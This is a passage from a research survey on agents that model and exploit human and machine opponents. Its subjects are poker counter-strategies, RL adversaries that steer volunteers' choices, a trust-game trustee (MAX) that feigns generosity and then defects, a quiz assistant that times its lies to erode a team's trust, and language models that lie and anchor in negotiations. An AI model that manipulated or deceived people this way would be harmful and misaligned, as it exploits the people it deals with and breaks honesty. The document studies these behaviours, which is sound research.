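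The researchers tested the method on an overly aggressive program that was close to equilibrium and could lose at most 28 thousandths of a bet per game to the counter-strategies they considered. Data-biased responses remained useful with any amount of data, although they gained very little with only 100 or 1,000 observed games. Even then, they added little risk unless p_max was 1. The responses could also be built from the program's games against itself, though these were less useful than games against Probe.

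### Risking only what the opponent has given away

These methods accept a small expected loss if the opponent is stronger than the model predicts. An agent can avoid this loss by risking only what it has already gained from the opponent's mistakes. Ganzfried and Sandholm worked out how to do this in 2015, having earlier conjectured that it was impossible. Jeary and Turrini (2023) explain the method in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*.

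The agent keeps a running balance that starts at zero and grows when the opponent makes a "gift", which is a choice that loses value even against an equilibrium strategy. If gifts so far are worth 0.4 chips in expectation, the agent may play a policy that would lose at most 0.4 chips in expectation to a perfect opponent. In one algorithm, the agent plays an equilibrium strategy until the balance covers the full exploitability of the best response, then switches to that response. After each hand, the algorithm updates the balance on the pessimistic assumption that the opponent would have played perfectly except where it saw them do otherwise. The agent can still lose through bad luck, but its expected total never falls below the value of the game.

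Rock, paper, scissors has no gifts, because every move breaks even against random play. In poker, folding an unbeatable hand is an obvious gift. People do make such mistakes. Ponsen, de Jong and Lanctot (2014) write in *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria and Robust Best-Responses Using Sampling* that even experienced players of complex games often choose moves they should never choose.

Many habits that an agent can exploit are not gifts, however. In the bluffing example, folding 60% of the time costs the opponent nothing against an agent that bluffs at the equilibrium rate, because the agent earns 0.75P whatever the opponent does. The habit loses money only when the agent bluffs more often, and the agent can't do that until it has won enough from another mistake to cover the risk.

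The original algorithms also need an exact equilibrium strategy, which nobody has for a game as large as no-limit hold'em. Jeary and Turrini start from an approximate equilibrium and guarantee only that the agent does no worse than that strategy's worst case, so the guarantee is weak if the starting strategy is poor.

### Learning to read past hands

AlphaExploitem, introduced by Murgoci and colleagues in 2026, is a neural network that plays poker without a separate opponent model. Its inputs are the agent's cards, the betting in the current hand, and a record of every earlier hand against the same opponent. One part of the network condenses each past hand into a short list of numbers, and another combines these lists into a summary of the session, without anyone specifying which statistics matter.

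The network trained by reinforcement learning against three groups of opponents: the strongest of its own past versions, a broader set of past versions with more varied faults, and a set of weak scripted players. The scripted players exaggerated familiar poker types, such as the "maniac", who raises 95% of the time, and the "calling station", who always calls. The network had to infer its opponent's type from the record.

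The researchers tested it on two small poker games. Kuhn poker has three cards and one round of betting. Leduc hold'em has six cards and two rounds of betting, with one shared card revealed between the rounds. The table gives average winnings against the scripted training opponents, in big blinds per hand, a standard unit of betting.

| Agent's policy | Leduc | Kuhn |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaExploitem | about 1.0 | 0.38 |
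| Similar network without memory, trained only against past versions | about 0.5 | 0.03 |
| Exact or near-exact equilibrium | 0.41 | 0.08 |

The network without memory is a weak baseline in Kuhn because it earned less than equilibrium play. AlphaExploitem still earned almost five times as much as equilibrium play in Kuhn and more than twice as much in Leduc. Perfect best responses to the Leduc opponents would have averaged 1.53, so AlphaExploitem won roughly two thirds of the maximum possible. It won the most from reckless players, while very cautious players lose little to any opponent.

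To test how much of the winnings came from reading past hands, the researchers hid the history from the trained network. Its winnings fell from 1.10 to 0.54 in Leduc and from 0.38 to 0.09 in Kuhn. Against twelve Leduc opponents it had not met in training, they fell from 1.16 to 0.52, about what equilibrium play earns from the same opponents (0.53). All of its advantage over equilibrium play against these new opponents therefore depended on the history. But these opponents were also scripted, and several closely resembled those used in training, including a milder maniac that raised 75% of the time.

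AlphaExploitem also came close to breaking even against an equilibrium strategy, which Murgoci and colleagues take as evidence that it remained a sound player. This is a weak test of exploitability, because a strategy that is easy to exploit can also break even against an equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, where the equilibrium is to play at random, a player who always chooses paper breaks even on average against it but loses every round to someone who plays scissors. A stronger test would train or compute an adversary specifically to beat AlphaExploitem after it has settled on a model of its opponent.

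### Checking a counter-strategy before playing it

Li and Huang's system, CS-RNR (confidence-scheduled restricted responses), runs that kind of check on every policy before using it. They divide the opponent's decisions in Leduc into 12 groups, according to the cards and whether the opponent is facing a raise. The system counts the actions in each group and calculates a range of plausible frequencies. It treats a habit as real only when the whole range lies more than 10 percentage points from the equilibrium frequency. It then assumes the mildest version of the habit that fits the data.

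From this cautious model, the system computes restricted responses for several values of p. It searches the entire game to find the most a perfect opponent could win against each response, and rejects any that could lose more than a set limit, here 0.15 chips a hand. A mistaken model can therefore reduce the agent's profit, but it can't push the expected loss above that limit.

Li and Huang tested CS-RNR against 24 scripted opponents, in ten sessions of 800 hands per opponent. They compared it with an all-or-nothing rule that plays the equilibrium, tries a possible counter-strategy in a tenth of hands, and switches to a full best response once the trial winnings show that the counter-strategy is profitable. Other versions flipped a coin between best response and equilibrium, or kept p fixed at 0.5 without checking the result. The gains below are for the last fifth of each session.

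| Method | Average gain over equilibrium (chips a hand) | Highest exploitability of any policy played |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing rule | 0.034 | Not checked |
| Coin flip between best response and equilibrium | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response, p fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| CS-RNR | 0.209 | 0.150 |
| Best response with perfect knowledge | 1.169 | 6.11 |

CS-RNR gained 6.2 times as much as the all-or-nothing rule. That rule lost money to three opponents because it kept spending money on inconclusive trials. The coin flip gained slightly more than CS-RNR but was nearly 14 times as exploitable. The fixed restricted response did almost as well as CS-RNR on both measures, so the check's main benefit is the guarantee rather than extra profit. With p fixed at 0.7, the same method exceeded the budget by 65% against a smaller set of opponents.

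The system's 0.209 is only 18% of what perfect knowledge would earn. Li and Huang report a much better result against one opponent who called too often, where a restricted response captured 46% of the best-response gain with 6% of the exploitability. But that agent had an exact model of the opponent from the start, and most of the profit is lost in learning the model.

Half of the 24 opponents played perfectly except for one or two glaring blunders, and the other half made small errors at every decision. Nearly all the profit came from the first group. A restricted response with p fixed at 0.5 gained 0.370 chips a hand against the first group and 0.017 against the second. Li and Huang say that small errors spread over many decisions arise naturally in human play, so the second group probably represents human players better.

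Small errors take a long time to confirm. If an opponent takes some action 28% of the time instead of 10%, the system needs about 1,000 observations of that type of decision to confirm the error, and an 800-hand session provides between 40 and 155. When Li and Huang ran longer sessions, with a detector better suited to them, CS-RNR found something to exploit in one of the 12 opponents with small errors after 800 hands, five after 2,400 and seven after 5,000. A regular on a poker site could easily play 5,000 hands, but a casual player would probably leave long before the system acted.

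The check limited the agent's losses against opponents who set traps. One such opponent played badly until the agent began to exploit it, then switched to the best possible reply. CS-RNR lost an average of 0.009 chips a hand to it, while the same system without a budget lost 1.25.

The check requires searching the whole game. This takes about three milliseconds in Leduc, which has 288 distinct situations, but two-player no-limit hold'em has about 10^161 decision points. Programs for games of that size search only a few steps ahead. Earlier methods for exploiting opponents in these games assumed perfect play beyond that point, so they missed any mistake the opponent would make later. Milec and colleagues replaced that assumption with predictions from the opponent model, and more than doubled the gain in poker and battleship against opponents whose mistakes came late.

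### From scripted opponents to people

These results for restricted responses, data-biased responses, AlphaExploitem and CS-RNR all come from games against programs rather than people, and most of the programs followed fixed rules. Murgoci and colleagues make the usual assumption that a weak player doesn't adapt. One of their test opponents switched between maniac and constant folder every 50 hands, whether or not it was losing. In the rock-paper-scissors experiments described earlier, people became harder to exploit once a bot started exploiting them, and some beat it.

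Poker players may respond more slowly, because luck hides the cause of their losses and they often don't see their opponent's cards. Someone who folds to a bluff, for example, usually doesn't find out it was one. Luck and hidden cards also slow the agent's learning, so it is hard to say which side would benefit more. An experiment would need to have people play several thousand hands against an exploiting agent and an equilibrium agent, without telling them which was which, and compare their losses over time.

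Programs played against people in the early years of this research, and *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, 2007) lists competitions against expert humans among the ways of showing the value of these methods. One program in the First Man-Machine Poker Championship was Orange, whose designers made it aggressive by training it in a game where the winner received 7% extra. This style might trouble people in general, but it was fixed and did not respond to a particular person's habits, so Orange's results would be weak evidence of how well a program can exploit an individual.

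Reports differ on how well language models play poker. Murgoci and colleagues, citing a 2026 benchmark, write that these models struggle to match specialised poker programs, especially against equilibrium play. Li and Huang claim, citing their own earlier work, that language models can play strongly through prompting alone, without poker training or a solver. Both may be right, since a strong player can still lose to the best programs. Neither result shows how well a language model can identify one person's habits and profit from them, which is a different skill from playing soundly against everyone.

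### Whose safety

"Safe" in this research means that the agent can't lose much. CS-RNR's budget limits what the agent could lose to a perfect opponent, but not what it may win from a weak one. Ganzfried and Sandholm's running balance similarly lets the agent exploit a person more freely the more they give away through mistakes, so a beginner who folds unbeatable hands soon faces the agent's most aggressive policy. A cap on the person's losses would have to be a separate part of the training objective.

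People who play poker for money may accept that opponents will exploit their habits, but they have not agreed to this when a program on a poker site poses as a human. Pluribus's code was kept secret to prevent that use, even though Pluribus did not model its opponents. An agent that did would have another reason to look for beginners, because their mistakes are the most profitable to exploit.

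## Steering a person's choices over many rounds

A poker agent wins money from mistakes its opponent already makes. An agent that controls what a person sees or earns in each round can also change what the person does in the next one, and it may give up some reward early to gain more later. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) built agents that plan this way and tested them on online volunteers in three tasks: a repeated choice between two squares, a test of self-control, and a game about trusting a partner with money. They called every agent an "adversary", although they trained one to produce an equal outcome.

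### Practising on a model of people

Reinforcement learning needs far more practice than volunteers can provide. In the two-choice task, the researchers trained agents for up to 900,000 steps, while each volunteer made 100 choices. They therefore worked in three stages.

1. They took records of people doing the task with nobody trying to steer them, and fitted a small recurrent neural network to those records. The researchers then froze this human model, so that later training could not alter it.
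2. An agent practised against the human model by reinforcement learning. The agent chose the rewards or symbols, the model responded as a person might, and the agent scored when the response suited its training objective.
3. The agent met new people. In the two-choice task and the trust game, the human model ran alongside without making any choices itself. It updated its summary of the person's history after each real choice, and the agent used that summary to pick its next move.

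The agent's policy did not change during the third stage. The general patterns it used came from earlier participants, and during a session the system tracked only the current person's history. In a press release, CSIRO (2021), the Australian research agency where Dezfouli and Nock worked, described the machine as gaining insights from participants' responses and then targeting their weaknesses. The method is easier to apply than that description suggests, because anyone with records of ordinary behaviour can do most of the preparation before meeting the people they want to steer.

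### Rewards that nobody sees

The two-choice task came from Dan and Loewenstein's *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (2019), which announced a competition to find the best way to influence people's choices. In each of 100 rounds, the person picked the left or right square and saw either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. Before each choice, the agent decided whether each square would carry a reward. Its goal was to get the person to choose one square, the target, as often as possible.

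The agent had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so someone who always picked the same square would collect 25 cents whichever one it was. An agent that assigned the rewards at random would have given people no reason to prefer either square.

The agent can get around the limit because rewards the person doesn't find still count towards it. If the agent puts a reward on the other square in a round when the person picks the target, that reward counts as one of the 25, but the person never learns it was there. Dezfouli and his coauthors call this "burning" a reward. Suppose the human model predicts a 90% chance that the person will pick the target. The person then has only a 10% chance of finding a reward on the other square, so if the agent places all 25 in such rounds, the person will find two or three on average. A person still choosing at random would find about 12.

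The agent must first create the preference that makes burning possible. In simulations against the human model, it began with an unbroken run of rewards on the target. Once the model was likely to keep choosing the target, the agent rewarded that choice only occasionally, which was enough to maintain the preference and saved rewards for later. Meanwhile, it burned the other square's rewards. If the model started choosing the other square, the agent briefly rewarded the target more often.

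One simulated player would occasionally try the other square, find nothing, and go straight back to the target. The agent learned to put a reward there in the round just after each visit to the other square, when the player was least likely to look there again.

The researchers had trained this human model on data from 484 people in Dan and Loewenstein's study. When 157 new people faced the agent, they chose the target 70% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected with no preference. The human model had chosen the target 76.4% of the time, so the agent moved real people about three quarters as far from an even split.

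To test whether the agent depended on specifically human habits, the researchers trained another one against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates how much each option is worth and updates the estimate after every reward. That agent steered Q-learning to the target 73.4% of the time. Steering well required a good model of the particular kind of learner, since most of the effect disappeared when the researchers swapped the agents. The agent trained on human data reached only 55.2% against Q-learning, and the one trained on Q-learning reached 58.1% against the human model.

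A designer with the right hunch about people can do just as well without a trained model. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes a hand-written rule, entered in Dan and Loewenstein's competition, based on the idea that people like regularity. The rule first rewarded every second choice of the target, then every third, then every fourth, then every fifth. Choosing the other square interrupted the pattern. The rule hid most of the other square's rewards in rounds when the person seemed committed to the target, and left the rest to the end.

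The 262 people who faced this rule chose the target 69.8% of the time, nearly the same as with Dezfouli and colleagues' agent. With the learned method, nobody has to guess the habit first, an advantage that matters more in tasks where psychologists have no good hunch.

Accounts of the competition disagree about which approach worked best. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025) concludes that mathematical models of choice shaped behaviour better than psychological principles did, and Technion UK (2025) reports that the most effective schedule came from a computational model called CATIE. But Shani-Narkiss and his coauthors found that their psychological rule beat every other entry. The accounts probably differ because the competition had separate tracks for schedules fixed in advance and for rules that react to each choice. A reactive rule has an advantage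 because it can wait until the person is focused on another option.

The steering cost people little money. Those who faced the pattern rule found about 25 rewards on average, as many as random choice would earn. Those whose choices were closest to an even split found 28, against 24.6 for the rest, so a strong preference for either square may have cost about three cents. More worryingly, people who were trying to earn as much as possible came to clearly prefer one of two options that had the same number of rewards, based on evidence the agent had selected for them.

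### Making mistakes more likely

In the second task, volunteers saw 350 symbols and had to press the space bar for a common one, such as an orange circle, and do nothing for a rare one, such as a blue triangle. The rare symbol made up 10% of the total. People get used to pressing, so they sometimes press when they shouldn't. The agent controlled only the order of the symbols, and its goal was to cause as many errors as possible.

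This agent relied entirely on habits that people share, because it received no information about how the individual was doing. It had learned those habits from a human model fitted to 770 volunteers. The 139 people who faced its sequences made 11.7 errors on average, 23% more than the average of 9.5 when the order was random.

The agent's main tactic was to spread rare symbols across the session but put more of them in the later rounds, when the earlier volunteers had made more errors on them. Putting them all at the end would probably have backfired, because people would then have had to stay alert for only a short time.

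Dezfouli and his coauthors admit that two extra errors may look modest, but argue that any significant change is an achievement in such a simple task. The figure is also less certain than the one for the two squares. The researchers collected the random-order data first, to train their model of human behavior, so some of the difference could come from testing different people later. They excluded anyone who made 32 or more errors, which might have hidden part of the effect if the agent's sequences pushed some people over that limit.

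### The trust game

The third task has two roles, an investor and a trustee. Volunteers played the investor for ten rounds and the agent played the trustee. In each round, the investor receives 20 units and sends the trustee any amount x. The experimenter triples it, and the trustee returns a share r of the tripled sum. The payoffs for the round are

investor: 20 − x + 3xr

trustee: 3x(1 − r)

The players together earn 20 + 2x, so each unit invested adds two units to the total. But the investor gains from investing only if r is more than one third, because each unit invested has to bring back more than one.

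Setting the payoffs equal gives 20 − x + 3xr = 3x − 3xr, and therefore

r = (4x − 20)/(6x)

| Amount invested | Tripled sum | Share returned for an equal split | Each player earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| 10 | 30 | 1/3 | 20 |
| 15 | 45 | 4/9 | 25 |
| 20 | 60 | 1/2 | 30 |

If the investor sends less than 5 units, an equal split is impossible, because the investor has more than the trustee even if the trustee returns nothing. If the investor sends 10, an equal split gives each player 20, which is what the investor would have had by keeping the money. The investor therefore gains from an equal split only after sending more than 10.

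A trustee who cares only about money has no reason to return anything in the last round. An investor who foresees this will send nothing in that round, so the trustee has no reason to repay in the round before, and so on back to the start. Real people don't follow this reasoning very far, and typically send about half of what they have.

To build the human model, Dezfouli and his coauthors had 232 people play with a trustee that returned 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% at random. People generally invested more after a generous repayment. This habit is sensible with a consistent partner and becomes a costly mistake only when the partner's past behaviour is a bad guide to the future. A trustee can create that situation by being generous for a few rounds and then stopping.

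The researchers trained two agents, MAX and FAIR, against the same human model. MAX's reward in each round was the money it kept. FAIR received no reward until the tenth round, when it lost one point for every unit of difference between its total earnings and the investor's. Both agents chose from the same five repayment levels.

MAX, which played 209 people, started with high repayments and then cut them sharply, returning nothing in the last round. When someone invested only about 4 units early on, it sometimes returned as much as 75% of the tripled sum, keeping 3 units when it could have kept 12. Giving up those 9 units was worthwhile if the person then sent 8 units instead of 4, because the tripled sum would rise by 12.

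FAIR played 155 people. It repaid more, and their investments rose over the rounds. When people sent about 10 units, it returned around 30%, close to the one third that splits the money equally. It also repaid very small investments generously in the early rounds, since it couldn't equalise earnings while people were sending less than 5 units.

Both agents achieved their objectives. MAX earned significantly more than FAIR or the random trustee, and FAIR ended with a smaller gap between the players' earnings than the other two. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) reused these data in *Adversarial Testing in LLMs*. They put MAX's average earnings at 273 units over the ten rounds and describe FAIR's games as a win for both sides.

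Whether people lost by playing MAX depends on the comparison. Someone who never invested would finish with 200 units. If MAX took 273, the investor finished with twice the total they invested, minus 73, so people had to invest more than 13.65 units a round on average to finish with more than 200. They did worse than they could have with a trustee who shared equally. Investing all 20 units every round would then have earned each player 300.

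Distrust protects an investor from MAX but also limits what the investor can earn with FAIR. Zhang and colleagues put language models in the investor's role, each against agents trained on that model's own play. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 rarely invested more than 10 units, and their MAX opponents earned less than the models did. But both models were also cautious with FAIR, which lowered earnings on both sides. GPT-3.5 kept investing despite poor repayments, and its MAX opponent earned 377 units, more than MAX earned from people. These models are now old, so the results are more useful for understanding the game than for understanding current systems.

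A model that was hard to exploit in one task could be easy to exploit in another. In the two-choice task, agents steered GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 to the target option more than 90% of the time, far more often than they steered people, because both models tended to settle on one option and keep choosing it.

### What changing only the objective shows

MAX and FAIR were rewarded for different things, but they had the same human model, training method and available moves. Both relied on people's habit of investing more after a good repayment. MAX used this habit to collect larger sums that it then kept, while FAIR used it to reach investments large enough to share equally. No one could have told the two agents apart by checking how well the human model predicted people.

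The agents' early behaviour might not have helped people much in telling them apart either. Both sometimes began with generous repayments to encourage investment, so a person who judged the trustee by its first few rounds could easily have mistaken MAX for FAIR. By the definitions used earlier, both agents influenced people, but MAX's early repayments come much closer to manipulation because they worked by leading people to expect generosity that MAX was not going to sustain.

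FAIR's objective measured only the difference between the two players' totals, not how much the person earned. If someone had invested 5 units in every round and got nothing back, both players would have finished with 150 and FAIR would have had a perfect score, although the person would have been 50 units better off keeping the money. The experiment therefore shows that the same model can serve an agent that takes as much as possible (MAX) and one that equalises the totals (FAIR), but it doesn't directly test an agent that tries to benefit the person.

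A later experiment from Google DeepMind came closer to that. *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) used the same three stages in a trust game where four people depended on a shared pool of 200 units. In each round an agent divided resources from the pool among the players, who could keep what they received or give some back. Whatever they gave back grew by 40%, up to the pool's limit, and the game ended early if the pool ran out. The agent was trained to maximise the total amount the players kept over the whole game.

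The researchers compared the agent with three fixed rules, using 40 new groups of four people for each. The best rule gave each player a share in proportion to what they had last returned. Players kept about 150% more in total with the agent than with that rule, and the money was more evenly divided. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount, was just over 0.2 with the agent and just under 0.4 with the proportional rule.

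The agent still used people's reactions to steer them. It often gave nothing to players who had returned little, but usually let them back in after a short time. Under the proportional rule, anyone who returned nothing was permanently excluded, and many games ended with a single player keeping the pool going. Koster and colleagues' agent punished people to keep them contributing, which made the group richer but left some players without income for a few rounds.

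This study used a different game and a different model of human behavior, so it doesn't repeat the comparison between MAX and FAIR. But it weakens the argument that such models are mainly useful for taking money from people.

### How far the results carry over

CSIRO quoted Dezfouli as saying that the research was "theoretical" but that its implications were "potentially quite staggering". The low stakes are a reason for some caution about those implications. The volunteers were anonymous workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, who received 40 cents for taking part and one cent per unit in the trust game. Even a perfect equal partnership would have earned them only $3 from the game, so working out what the trustee was doing may not have been worth the effort. People might be more careful with their savings, or they might be easier to steer if they were frightened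 of losing them.

The game also removed most of the ways people protect themselves. Volunteers could reduce their investment, but they couldn't ask the trustee for an explanation, check what had happened to other investors or move to a different trustee. But the agent had only ten rounds, while a company that deals with the same person for years could spread the generous phase over months and learn much more about when that person is likely to leave.

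Another, more technical concern is distribution shift, because the agent had to predict how people would respond to deliberate steering, using data from games in which nobody was steering them. A trustee choosing at random would repay 75% in the first two rounds and nothing in the next three only once in 3,125 games on average, so probably none of the 232 people in the training data had met that exact sequence. The human model's prediction for it was therefore extrapolated from other sequences, and an agent trained against that model could learn to exploit its errors.

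To limit this problem, Dezfouli and colleagues used very small networks. The one for the trust game had just three internal units, according to their supplement. Both trust-game agents still did slightly worse with people than with the human model, as the two-choice agent had. The researchers suggest that part of the gap may come from training and testing on different groups of volunteers. As a remedy, they propose collecting data from people facing the agent, refitting the human model and training the agent again.

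Koster and colleagues reduced the shift by training their simulated players from the start on several hundred games played under a range of allocation rules. The simulated players then behaved almost exactly like the new participants. Later, the researchers retrained the agent on all the data they had collected. The operator of a live service could retrain continuously, so the weaker effects on people in the 2020 experiments probably aren't an upper limit.

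It also matters whether people know their partner is an AI. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* found that people made choices that lowered payoffs in all five of its games, including a trust game, when their partner was an AI system. An agent that identified itself as an AI might therefore attract smaller investments than MAX did. That would protect people from a trustee like MAX but also make it harder for one like FAIR to help them.

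Steering people by building trust has since worked outside money games. In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) had 25 teams of three students answer 25 rounds of trivia questions with an AI assistant. After discussing each question, the students divided points among themselves and the assistant according to whose answers they trusted, and the team scored the points it had given to whoever was right. For the first ten rounds, the assistant was correct 75% of the time. For the remaining 15, without telling the students, it timed its wrong answers to do the most damage.

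The assistant had to plan ahead because each wrong answer would reduce its influence later. It lied by backing the team's most accurate player in rounds when that player was wrong, which made the wrong answer look more credible. The researchers tried two models for predicting people's trust. One was a formula that counted each member's successes and failures, and the other was a neural network that used the last five rounds. The assistant harmed the teams with either model, but it posed the greater risk with the neural network, which predicted trust better.

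The researchers measured the harm against each team's own first ten rounds, so tiredness or a change in the difficulty of the questions could explain some of it. As the assistant's mistakes accumulated, the students gave fewer points to its answers, and their trust in it fell faster than their trust in one another, so each lie weakened the trust that the next one depended on. The people choosing between two squares lacked this protection because they never saw the rewards they had missed. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues later reanalysed that task and proposed auditing records of people's choices for signs of steering.

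## Negotiating with people whose habits are known

Investors in the trust game could only choose how much money to send. In a negotiation, a person can also make a counteroffer or walk away, so an agent has to predict those reactions too. Bargaining among several players, as in the board game *Diplomacy*, adds promises and alliances, but it has the same basic parts as a sale between two people.

### The parts of a bargain

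Suppose an item costs a seller 60 and a buyer would pay at most 100 for it. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) These are their reservation prices, at which each would do just as well by walking away. Any price between them leaves both sides better off than no deal, and this range is called the zone of possible agreement. A reservation price depends on a person's alternatives, so a buyer who can get the same item elsewhere for 90 shouldn't pay more than 90 here.

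Usually, neither side knows the other's limit. The seller makes a first offer, the buyer counters, and both make concessions until they agree or one leaves. If they agree on 78, the seller gains 18 and the buyer gains 22.

Anchoring is the habit of letting the first number mentioned pull later judgments towards it. Suppose the seller has learned that raising the opening offer by 1 raises the final price by 0.3. Opening at 95 instead of 85 then raises the final price by 3. But the seller loses the whole profit if the sale falls through, so the human model also has to predict how many buyers a high opening offer will drive away.

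| First offer | Final price | Buyers who leave | Average profit per buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 78 | 0% | 18.0 |
| 95 | 81 | 5% | 20.0 |
| 105 | 84 | 15% | 20.4 |
| 115 | 87 | 30% | 18.9 |

The best of these openings is 105. If the seller could recognise buyers who never leave, it would open at 115 or higher with them, and they would pay the most.

A buyer who doesn't know the seller's costs is right to adjust a little to a high first offer, because it may mean that those costs are high. Anchoring hurts the buyer only when they adjust more than the offer's information justifies, as they might even after learning that the seller inflates its openings on purpose.

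### Early agents that learned from people

Researchers built agents to bargain with people long before language models could hold a conversation. KBAgent, which Oshrat, Lin and Kraus presented in 2009, negotiated with each person only once, so it could learn little about them. It used a small database of other people's negotiations to estimate which offers each person would accept or propose. In experiments, it got better deals for itself than people did in the same role. Rosenfeld, Kraus and colleagues followed it in 2014 with NegoChat, which negotiated in ordinary language and settled issues one at a time, as people tend to do.

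People accept an offer partly because of what they want and partly because they misjudge it, and a record of acceptances like KBAgent's doesn't separate the two reasons. Some of KBAgent's advantage may therefore have come from finding deals that suited people rather than from exploiting their habits. The field is still active, and ANAC, a competition for automated negotiators, expects to run its league for agents that negotiate with humans again in 2027.

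### The same game for people and machines

Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, compared people, language models and purpose-built Bayesian agents in a trading game. Three players each start with ten chips of each colour. Green chips are worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player has a private value for every other colour, between 10 cents and $1. Someone who values blue chips at 20 cents can profit by selling them to someone who values them at 90 cents. Each player proposes three swaps, which the others accept or refuse. The researchers had 216 people play 144 games, paid each person their gains from one of their two games, and then repeated the games with the artificial players.

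A Bayesian agent starts by treating every combination of the other players' private values as equally likely. Whenever someone accepts or refuses a swap, the agent rules out the values that would have made that choice irrational. It then proposes the swap with the highest expected gain, which is its own gain multiplied by the probability that somebody accepts.

The Bayesian groups achieved 74–80% of the largest possible total gain from trading, depending on the number of colours. People and GPT-4o achieved 54–69%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro achieved 42–45%. The Bayesian agents usually asked for more chips than they offered, and the other players often refused. People tended to offer one chip for one. The language models, both now old, often offered more chips than they asked for, and other copies of the same model usually accepted.

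This doesn't show that aggressive agents can beat fair-minded people, because the researchers never mixed the groups, so the Bayesian agents traded only with one another. The scores are also group totals, so they measure how many of the worthwhile trades a group found rather than how much one player took from the rest. A Bayesian agent playing against people would start with a mistaken model of them, since it assumes that everyone accepts any swap that leaves them even slightly better off. Someone who insisted on equal numbers of chips would refuse many of its offers, and the agent would draw the wrong conclusions from those refusals about how much that person valued their chips.

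### Is it skill or knowledge of the person?

In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had students at the end of an MBA negotiation course negotiate with OpenAI's GPT-5, a language model that newer models have since replaced. In one exercise, students sold a property to GPT-5 and negotiated only the price. Across 68 deals, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the gain to be shared, leaving the students 39.7%.

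The students did better in a seven-issue job negotiation, for which they had just been coached. They took an average of 53.8% across 40 deals, although this lead was not statistically significant. When several issues are open, one side can trade something it cares little about for something it values, so there is more to gain than by haggling over a price.

GPT-5 did well on price, but the experiment doesn't show that it did so by using the students' habits. GPT-5 had no records of how earlier students had bargained. In half of the 68 sessions, it had extra instructions to track what the other side seemed to want and plan each round, which is closer to modeling the person it was bargaining with. Its average share was higher in those sessions, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.21). GPT-5 always bought from the students, so some of its lead may have come from being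 the buyer. The shares also leave out the roughly 8% of price negotiations that ended without a deal.

Lying is another possible explanation. In negotiations between models, those that lied more than their opponents tended to take a larger share. Lies were often more common when price was the only issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of lying was 50.4% in those negotiations and 23.3% in negotiations over several issues. An invented rival bid doesn't depend on a bias. It can deceive a perfectly rational person, because they have no way to check it.

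Accurate knowledge of the other side may be little help to an agent that can't use it. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had language models bargain over ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery and warranty. In some conditions, one side's instructions included a ranked list of the other side's priorities. A skilled seller who learned that the buyer wanted quick delivery would offer it in exchange for a higher price.

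The models described the other side's priorities accurately and early in their reasoning, but then often conceded those points without getting enough in return. When only the seller had the list, the buyer did better and the seller did worse than when neither side had one. Making the models write down a concession and a matching demand before each offer made single offers look shrewder but didn't make the final deals more efficient. *PieArena* suggests that stronger models may bargain better, but Cosentino and colleagues' result is still a reason not to assume that an agent that models people well can also exploit them well.

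In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), models that knew more than the other side gained little from it. They were systematically dishonest, but their dishonesty didn't get them better deals. Reinforcement learning on bargaining results still produced deceptive policies.

KBAgent is therefore still the clearest case here of an agent gaining from a learned model of people, though even that model didn't isolate a bias. GPT-5's results with the students are evidence of skill. To separate skill from the use of a known habit, researchers could measure how strongly each person responds to first offers, then have each person negotiate with two equally capable agents, only one of which receives that measurement. The difference in price would show how much knowing the habit helped.

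### Language models have habits too

The table at the start of this section could also describe a sale to a software agent. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) simulated bargaining over 161 items from online classified advertisements. In one condition, they instructed the seller to open above its target price. In another, they also warned the buyer about this tactic. The table shows the buyer's average result on a scale where 1 means paying its target price and 0 means paying the most it should accept. Models marked with an asterisk reason at length before they answer.

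| Buyer | No instruction to anchor | Seller opens high | Seller opens high, buyer warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | −0.41 | −0.35 |
| o1* | 0.21 | −0.19 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.00 | −0.39 | −0.20 |
| QwQ* | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.30 |

The warning told the buyer that the opening offer was inflated and so carried less information about the seller's costs, but it helped GPT-4o very little. QwQ lost nothing once warned. Without a warning, o1 lost about as much as GPT-4o, so long reasoning seems to help most when the buyer knows what to look for. Takenami and colleagues cite a property valuation study in which warning people about anchoring didn't remove the effect either.

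A buyer can also be more satisfied with a worse deal. In one simulated apartment rental, the seller opened at $2,550 and settled at $2,150 without anchoring, but opened at $2,750 and settled at $2,450 with it. The buyer paid $300 more but rated the process and the relationship more highly, probably because it had talked the seller down by a visible amount. In 32 of 50 pairs of GPT-4o negotiations that the researchers read closely, the buyer was more satisfied when the seller had anchored. Satisfaction surveys would therefore be a poor way to detect this kind of exploitation.

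More recent models also seem to anchor, though one widely used measure probably exaggerates how much. In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) had models bargain with copies of themselves. The correlation between the first offer and the final price was 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They expressed both prices as positions between the seller's and buyer's limits, which varied from game to game. If a model always opened at 50 and settled at 45, the two positions would rise and fall together as the limits changed, even if the opening had no effect on the outcome. Openings did cluster at round numbers, especially 50. This is itself a habit, and an opponent aware of it would learn little about the seller's costs from the opening.

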